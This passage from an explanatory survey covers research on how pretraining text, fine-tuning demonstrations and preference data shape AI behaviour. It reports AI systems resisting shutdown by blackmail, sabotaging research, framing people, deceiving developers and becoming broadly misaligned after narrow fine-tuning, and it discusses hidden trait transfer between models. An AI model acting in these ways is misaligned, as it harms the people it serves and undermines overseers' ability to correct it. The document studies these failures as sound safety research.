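### Text about AI systems

A chat model answers in the role of an AI assistant, so what people write about AI might affect its conduct more directly than what they write about burglars. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They use the term *alignment prior* for the mix of good and bad behavior that a base model draws on when prompted to play a particular character.

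The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The unfiltered model was trained on web text with its natural share of writing about AI. For the filtered model, they used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-humans, such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data, which they replaced with other documents from the same collection.

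The other two models learned from unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents were written as research papers, news articles, science fiction and other such formats, and showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents, the AI chose a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The other model's documents showed the AI choosing the aligned action and explained why it had avoided the alternative.

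The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly give it the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, based on textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

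| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would select the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model was only slightly better than chance, and the 51% doesn't show a tendency to misbehave. Adding bad examples had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. Adding good examples had a far larger effect, which extended to questions without matching documents.

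All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. When the prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. The model trained with bad examples was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Bad examples did have a lasting effect in some other versions of the experiment, which introduced the documents at different points in training.

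The later training was a weak test of whether the effects of earlier training last, because its safety data dealt mostly with toxicity and dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the model given good examples got slightly worse after the later training. They also didn't try the more elaborate methods that leading developers use.

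Good examples didn't have to be present from the start of training. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of base-model training, using about a tenth as much synthetic text, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they spread the examples throughout. Adding the examples lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

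It is tempting to conclude that a model becomes good by reading about good AI characters, but the experiments with fiction don't support this. Tice and colleagues put kind AI systems into public-domain novels, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and these stories worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. The dilemma documents did lower scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but they hardly changed broader personality traits. The models seem to have learned what an AI does in a certain kind of situation more than a general character. (Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution are a related attempt to teach character.)

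The experiment is also small by current standards, and the researchers could afford only one training run per model. The models chose between two written options, which is very different from an AI system acting on its own.

### Adding judgments to pretraining

Developers can also attach judgments to text people have already written. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this with models of 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of text. A classifier trained on people's ratings of online comments scored every sentence for toxicity. In the most successful method, conditional training, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to its score, and the model learned to predict the marked text as usual. To generate text, they started the model off with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score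 of its text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

In the novel example, a toxicity classifier would probably mark the cruel answers "bad" and the honest and flattering ones "good". After the "good" marker, a perfect imitator would then be honest 67% of the time (60 out of 90) and never cruel. But flattery would rise from 30% to 33%, because the classifier marks flattering answers "good" too. Deleting the cruel answers would give the same proportions, but a model trained with markers still learns what cruel answers look like.

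Including judgments from the start of training worked better than adding them later. Korbak and colleagues also took ordinary models that were half or nine tenths of the way through training and gave them judged text for the rest, but neither version caught up. On a second task, avoiding personal details such as phone numbers, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with markers from the start, 0.0018 with feedback for the second half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. The models with early markers also resisted hostile prompts better, although their behavior kept getting worse under repeated attacks.

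The "human preferences" in the title were measured by software, not by people comparing answers for this experiment. An existing classifier scored toxicity, and pattern-matching software detected personal details. The same tools graded the finished models, so whatever a tool missed in the training text it would also miss in the results.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied a wider range of judgments to the text used to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. A language model rewrote moderately unsafe text to add context and explain the risks. For example, it turned a caption about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The researchers turned the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons, then turned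 those dialogues into educational articles about ethics. They also scattered a warning marker through unsafe passages so that, when the model generated text, a search procedure could drop the continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests as the researchers added these measures one after another.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
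|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues took these measurements after safety fine-tuning the models and then training them briefly on math problems. Right after safety fine-tuning, all the models they compared refused almost everything. The math training was unrelated to safety but undid much of the fine-tuning in the models with ordinary pretraining. Warning markers showed the same pattern when the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, with about 30% of harmful requests succeeding.

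Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points and the refusals lowered it by 8.5, although the paper credits moral education with the largest gain. The paper also suggests that the model begins to internalize principles, but showing this would require a test that distinguishes internalized principles from practice at refusing. Each figure depends on what the model had already learned, so the order of the steps also matters.

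The benefit of starting safety interventions early in pretraining has exceptions. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data the same and started the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the pretraining tokens. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% often produced the most robust models. Starting from the beginning worked better when the developer also steered the model away from unsafe text during generation.

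### Recognizing bad conduct

Maini and colleagues found that training on only the safest text made models *more* likely to comply with harmful requests. They suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25% of the total. With more 4chan text, the base models wrote more toxic text, but probes of their internal activity also separated toxic from harmless sentences more accurately.

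Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so a rare concept shares its direction with unrelated ones, and pushing the model away from toxicity disturbs those too. With more examples, they argue, toxicity gets a direction of its own. Consistent with this, when they steered models away from toxicity during text generation, the models trained on some 4chan text reached a better balance between low toxicity and general ability. This held only up to a point, and they don't recommend a 25% share of 4chan text.

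Filtering out bad conduct can therefore remove some of the knowledge a model needs to recognize it, at least in small models and for toxicity, which is easier to spot than manipulation or a self-serving lie. Yet in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering lowered misalignment from 45% to 31%. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. To refuse a harmful request, a model must recognize it, whereas to answer the questions about AI, it must predict what a certain character would do, and filtering removed many bad examples of that character. The filtered model may also have lost some knowledge, since its answers on the personality tests moved closer to random guessing.

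The model trained on good examples did much better than the one trained on filtered data, even though its own training data included all the usual stories about dangerous AI. Many of the added documents also described the misaligned action, because the AI in them considered it before deciding against it.

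## What written demonstrations teach

The documents that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining describe how AI systems behave. Demonstrations are more direct, because they train the model to produce the behavior in its own answers. But the imitation loss covers only the prompts in the training set. If every demonstration praises a weak first novel, a model that fits them perfectly will praise weak first novels. The loss doesn't determine what the model will tell a manager about a failing project. The model might flatter only novelists, flatter everyone, or become dishonest in general. Experiments since 2025 have shown that a narrow set of demonstrations can change a model's behavior in surprisingly different situations.

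### Insecure code

In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in this data never asked for flawed code, and the assistant never warned them about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). After the training, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

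Most of the model's answers were still normal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions that the researchers picked after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen before anyone had seen the answers, so that figure is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved.

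Betley and colleagues also made two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had the users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned.

The control in which users requested insecure code is the more informative of the two, because its answers were identical to those in the original dataset. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on this control still write insecure code about as often as those trained on the original dataset. Both groups therefore learned to write insecure code from the same answers, but only the models that had seen it given to unsuspecting users became broadly misaligned.

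However, a legitimate purpose seems to weaken the model's generalization from bad code without always preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials to the questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The same note had almost no effect on GPT-4o (0.3%). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which requested insecure code caused some misalignment, though less than unrequested code did.

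### How far the effect extends

Demonstrations other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every area, while training on the correct ones did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which matters for anyone checking demonstrations by hand because subtle errors are also harder to spot.

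The effect is less consistent across models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code, only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Smaller models can still become misaligned with other data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues, who found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Harmful advice is presumably closer than insecure code to the behavior the tests measure.

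Misalignment also appeared late in training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before their other answers became measurably worse. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. That may be true for a developer who knows which data are bad and can test for the damage, but a developer who doesn't know the data are flawed has no reason to stop early.

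Adding good demonstrations to bad ones can make misaligned answers rare on ordinary questions without removing the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, but the rate was 25% when the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, the rate for answers in that format was still 22%.

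In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Adding good demonstrations afterwards has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and also saw almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. With the Python format, however, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, which is still small but would be missed by a standard test.

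It's unclear how much of this applies to demonstrations written by people. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues point out in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) that all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment were written by language models. Wang and colleagues also tried human data, and found broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A careless contractor may therefore do less damage than a model that produces thousands of bad answers in the same style.

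### Inferring a character

The difference between requested and unrequested code makes sense if the model learns what kind of assistant would give such answers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three Anthropic researchers, develop this explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In their account, a base model can take on many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. For each demonstration, they ask what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt, and they predict that training will make the assistant more like that character.

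We can illustrate the idea with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by how well it predicts the evidence. Suppose a model starts with a 98% probability that the assistant is careful, 1.9% that it is careless and 0.1% that it is malicious. Suppose also that a careful assistant would put an unrequested security flaw in 1% of its answers, a careless one in 20% and a malicious one in 80%. The table shows the probabilities after a few flawed answers. (The numbers are invented.)

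| Flawed answers seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| 2 | 7% | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 23% | 77% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have been about equally likely to supply it. Multiplying every row by the same number leaves the proportions unchanged, so the model would learn to write the code without learning anything about the assistant's character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, without learning to bully as they would if praised for real bullying.

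Wang and colleagues also found evidence inside the models. They compared GPT-4o before and after it was trained on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. The feature with the most control over misalignment was one they call the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Marks and colleagues note that this feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

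Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. They then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and agents that do harm. Training models on those documents didn't reliably produce misalignment. Misalignment did appear when they trained on the same content after a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers. Models apparently learn less about the assistant from text about a villain than from answers in the assistant's own voice, although the phrasing of model-written text may also contribute to the difference.

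The calculation above is too simple in some ways. It predicts a rapid change of character, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. It also assumes that one character gives all the answers. The model trained on fish recipes seems to have learned a good character for most subjects and a bad one for questions about the sea. Dubiński and colleagues call such characters conditional personas, which are harder to detect than a single bad character.

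Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their explanation is. They discuss mistakes that no human-like character would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and suggest that the model is trying to portray a competent assistant but lacks the ability. This is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because almost any behavior fits some character and proponents can explain the rest as a poor performance. The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments such as the control with requested code, where it clearly predicts a different result from simple imitation.

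### Demonstrations with reasons

Good demonstrations should also teach more than the act they show. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to use such demonstrations to correct a fault in its Claude models. Claude 4 models sometimes chose seriously harmful actions in fictional scenarios where they could send emails and use other tools. In one scenario, the model learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

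Kutasov and colleagues think gaps in the safety training were mostly responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They suggest that in the unfamiliar scenarios, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories. They tested this by changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. It still misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude, so the good character from safety training had only partly carried over.

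The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training the model on demonstrations of good behavior in similar scenarios. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios and used an AI judge to select demonstrations in which the assistant didn't take the harmful option. They trained the model on about 10,000 of these, or around 30 million tokens. The average rate of misbehavior across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

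Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting demonstrations by the scores of the preference model, Anthropic's reward model for RLHF, which is fitted to comparisons. This worked even less well than checking directly for the harmful action. They believe the scores were a poor measure of good behavior in these situations.

Next, the researchers gave the model that wrote the demonstrations extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and firmly opposed to deception. They removed these instructions before training. The new answers still avoided the harmful action, but they discussed the ethics of the situation more. In one example from the original data, an AI that assesses damage to ships declines to sabotage a rival system after briefly reviewing its goals. In an example written with the instructions, the AI explains that changing performance data would falsify records, then looks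 for an honest way to raise its concerns. Training on the new answers reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

| Demonstrations added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
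| Ethical advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

The most efficient demonstrations looked very different from the tests. In these, a user faces a difficult decision and the assistant gives advice, without having to act or use tools. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks how much more of the network automatic defenses should be allowed to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests ways to speed up their approval. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as about 28 times as much data resembling the tests. (The 1% in the table follows from the researchers' statement that the final rewriting reduced misbehavior nineteenfold. Their summary puts the result at zero.)

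In the final rewriting step, Claude revised each answer while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as it did without any new demonstrations. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' messages raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. So the subject of the conversations was not enough by itself, and most of the benefit depended on the quality of the assistant's answers.

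Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior is often more effective than demonstrating the behavior alone. Their results fit this but don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The extra instructions and the rewriting could also have changed the assistant's judgments, its tone and the care it took. A cleaner test would delete the reasons from the best demonstrations and change nothing else. Thoughtful answers did teach Claude far more than examples of good behavior alone, and the reasons are a likely explanation.

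Training on data that closely resemble a test can also make the test less useful. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like these, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. In an older version of Anthropic's automated safety assessment, the experimental model trained on advice scored best overall on avoiding misaligned behavior.

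### Documents and stories about Claude

The researchers also tried to change the character directly, before any demonstrations. They trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AI systems that behaved well. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was much higher than in the demonstration experiments because this test measured only blackmail and the models had received little other training, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

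Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, with narration that showed how the AI reached its decisions, set boundaries and dealt with criticism. None was about blackmail, but adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Tice and colleagues had much less success with kind AI characters in old novels. Anthropic wrote its stories to fit the constitution and to explain the characters' decisions. This may account for the difference, but Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features matter.

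They also turned the documents into conversations with the same information and compared the two formats. The documents taught the model the constitution's contents better, but models trained on either format did about equally well on open questions about Claude's values. The researchers suspect that a model trained on conversations about unfamiliar facts may learn that the assistant tends to make things up. If so, even a truthful demonstration can teach this habit when the model has no evidence that it is true.

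Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, so these results don't show that demonstrations work better than other kinds of feedback. They mostly used supervised fine-tuning because it let them try many datasets quickly. The benefits of the constitution documents and of good demonstrations also lasted through later reinforcement learning, during which the models continued to improve.

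Anthropic wrote the training data, trained the models and ran the tests, and it has an interest in showing that its models are safe. Other researchers can't repeat the work on Claude without the company's help. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may work differently for other developers and that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) lists a project on using synthetic documents to give models positive traits, so at least one other developer is exploring the approach.

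### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind found that removing the worst demonstrations from training data often works surprisingly poorly as a way to reduce bad behavior. Its interpretability team investigated the reasons in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026). Such filtering could matter a great deal for Gemini, because Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of the model's safety-relevant behavior to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together.

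The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a scenario like Anthropic's. To find the source, they took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show these traits. They collected several sets of answers to these prompts, each written by a different teacher model. One set came with Olmo's own training data, and others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set.

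Because the prompts and the base model stayed the same, any difference had to come from the answers. Blackmail and confusion about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not when the model learned from Olmo's data. Distress decreased when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

The team then mixed answers from Gemini and from Olmo's data. In 540 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers involved role-play. The table shows what happened to blackmail when the team handled only these prompts differently.

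| Answers to the 540 role-play prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo data | Yes |
| Removed | Olmo data | No |
| Olmo data | Gemini | No |
| Removed | Gemini | Yes |

Gemini's answers to about 5% of the prompts were enough to cause blackmail, and replacing those answers prevented it. Removing those prompts had almost no effect. The same pattern held for confusion about the date, with 734 prompts whose answers mentioned dates.

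This makes sense because removing the role-play prompts leaves no demonstrations of how to handle role-play, so the model has to generalize from Gemini's answers to other prompts. Replacement answers show it how to respond to the role-play prompts. Tice and colleagues found something similar in pretraining, where adding good examples of AI behavior helped much more than removing bad ones.

The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it readily slips into role-play, and that its answers pass on this tendency. But role-play wasn't the only way to cause blackmail. Almost every subset the team tried had some effect, including 89 safety prompts that at least one of the two models had refused to answer, which made up less than 1% of the data. The team calls the results preliminary. It chose most of the subsets by guessing, and it doesn't know which features of the remaining answers allow the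 traits to return after filtering.

### Signals that a reader can't see

Demonstrations may contain signals that no human reader would notice. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a case of this, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as one for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal and trained a student model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Cloud and colleagues also showed that misalignment can spread from teacher to student.

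Their explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Giving the teacher a preference moves its weights in some direction. Training the student to imitate the teacher's output, even on an unrelated task, moves the student's weights in a similar direction, so the student also picks up changes unrelated to the task. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a later finding by Schrodi and colleagues that most of the effect depends on a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have made different predictions. It also cautions that these experiments can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that only tends to mention what the teacher likes. This difference is important for moral behavior because a model can talk about cruelty without approving of it.

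Google DeepMind argued that subliminal learning didn't explain how traits passed between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it was thought to require shared starting weights and these models started from different ones. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found that shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary. They trained teacher models to prefer particular animals, trained student models on numbers the teachers generated, and compared the students with controls trained on numbers generated without that bias. The table shows how often a student was more likely to name the animal than every control, and by how much its probability typically rose in those cases. The tests used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families.

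| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

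Transfer between different models was usually weak, but it occurred more often than expected by chance. Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, preserving only those frequencies, students of three Pythia models still showed 40 to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo models, students showed only 5 to 36%.

Other researchers found no such transfer between larger models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals didn't carry over between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Subliminal learning is therefore still unlikely to explain most of what Gemini 3 Flash learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but different starting weights no longer rule it out. DeepMind also noted that the students' traits differed in strength from their teachers'. The students were less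 confused about the date and more prone to blackmail.

Two experiments provide stronger evidence against subliminal learning as an explanation of emergent misalignment. In the control where the user asked for insecure code, the assistant's answers were the same as in the original dataset, so any hidden signal in them was also the same, yet models trained on the two datasets behaved differently. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, without any text from a teacher. The models wrote their own answers and received only a score that rewarded incorrect ones. In their written reasoning, some of these models described themselves as having a "bad boy persona", which fits the idea that training had selected a different character.

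The Gemini results are harder to interpret. Training on different answers to the same prompts removed both blackmail and confusion about the date, so neither trait was fixed in pretraining or caused by the prompts alone. Distress didn't depend on the teacher in the way those two traits did, which is evidence against the model adopting a single Gemini character with all its traits. Several partly independent traits could still come from the personas a model infers from its demonstrations. But the filters may have missed mild versions of the bad behavior in the remaining answers. DeepMind's experiments can't yet distinguish between these explanations.

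## What comparisons contain and what a reward model makes of them

Anyone can read a demonstration and see what behavior it teaches, but a comparison usually doesn't include the reason for the judge's choice. Fitting a reward model to many such choices amounts to guessing the reasons, and the guess affects how the model scores answers that no judge has seen.

### What the conversations are about

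In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for human values in three public datasets. They derived seven categories of values from articles in philosophy, ethics and technology studies. Five annotators then used these categories to sort 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. The two largest categories were practical information (37%) and knowledge for its own sake (31%). Well-being and peace made up 6%, and justice and rights made up 3%.

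The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset. It assigned values in almost the same proportions to the winning and losing versions of the conversations. Knowledge made up 33.8% of the winners and 33.7% of the losers, and justice and rights 1.76% of both.

The two versions of a conversation differ only in the assistant's final reply, so they nearly always share a subject. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens of each conversation, so in longer ones it may never have reached the reply that the judge was evaluating. The audit therefore measures what people talked about, and its result doesn't mean that the judges were indifferent to values. Like InstructGPT's data, HH-RLHF contains relatively few conversations about moral questions, so a reward model has few examples of them to learn from.

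Obi and colleagues also found offensive answers among the winners. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the winning answer suggested changing the definition of a woman. It may have won only because the alternative was even worse, but training still raises its score relative to the loser's.

### Which features win

To find out what judges prefer, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied how winning responses differ from losing ones in seven datasets. They didn't decide in advance which differences to look for, and they left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems.

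The researchers embedded both answers in each pair and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Wang and colleagues used to find the toxic persona, to split these differences into 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers kept the descriptions that were also accurate on new pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

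These features predicted the judges' choices fairly well, achieving about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some judges also explained their choices in writing. An active feature matched 60% of those explanations, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The estimates are correlations, so a feature may predict the winner without being the reason it won.

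The table shows some of the results. LMArena is a website where visitors ask questions and vote on two chatbots' answers. For Community Alignment, a language model wrote sets of answers meant to express different values. The Reddit data come from users' reactions to each other's posts.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
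| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
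| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

HH-RLHF and LMArena conflict on refusals. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena examples and found that the losing answer had often correctly refused a toxic request, while the winner supplied unsafe content. This may be because visitors to LMArena vote on answers to their own requests, and someone who asks for harmful content presumably wants it. In half of the HH-RLHF comparisons, however, the less harmful answer counts as the winner. Developers often combine datasets like these, so one reward model may learn from both standards.

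The sustainability result shows how easy it is to mistake the reason for a choice. The examples suggest that judges disliked the remarks about sustainability because the remarks were irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the Community Alignment judges described themselves as politically left or center. A reward model trained on these choices could still give low scores to sustainability where it matters, such as in advice about building a house. Similarly, a reward model trained on the choices of judges who dislike needless hedging could penalize honest uncertainty.

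Judges can only express a preference about something that differs between the answers. PRISM and Community Alignment asked people to start conversations about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differed mostly in tone, style and willingness to engage with the subject. The Community Alignment answers differed more in content, for example in whether they discussed social justice. The way a developer generates the answers therefore limits which values the judges can reveal.

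### Length, jargon and vagueness

The two answers in an ordinary comparison usually differ in several features at once. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions kept the effects of rewriting from distorting the test. In one example, the plain version said that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the jargon version referred to "hemodynamic homeostasis".

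The researchers scored 100 pairs per feature with four reward models, all trained on a public collection of comparisons called Skywork. They also took the majority choice of three people for each pair. For jargon and for vagueness, the models' choices differed from the human majority on more than half of the pairs, and the models scored the worse version higher much more often than people chose it. The models also tended to score lists higher, but people tended to choose lists too, and their choices differed on only about 15% of those pairs.

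The training data contained a much weaker preference for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn slight imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences.

Some of this amplification comes from the way the test counts preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. If two answers differ only in jargon, a reward model that has learned this gap exactly gives the jargon version a slightly higher score every time. The test records only which version scores higher, so the measured preference for jargon would be 100%.

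The effect of preference optimization depends on the size of the gap. A gap of 0.18 multiplies the odds of using jargon by 1.2 when β is 1 and by 2.4 when β is 0.2. A slight preference can have a considerable effect under strong optimization, but we can't tell how much from the percentages in the test.

The human judges also liked jargon less in the artificial pairs than the training data would suggest. Bharadwaj and colleagues think a feature is easier to notice when little else differs. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with real expertise, and a reward model that can't separate the two will reward both. The experiment used only single questions in English, and the human majority is somewhat noisy because each pair had only three judges.

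### How one score hides a minority

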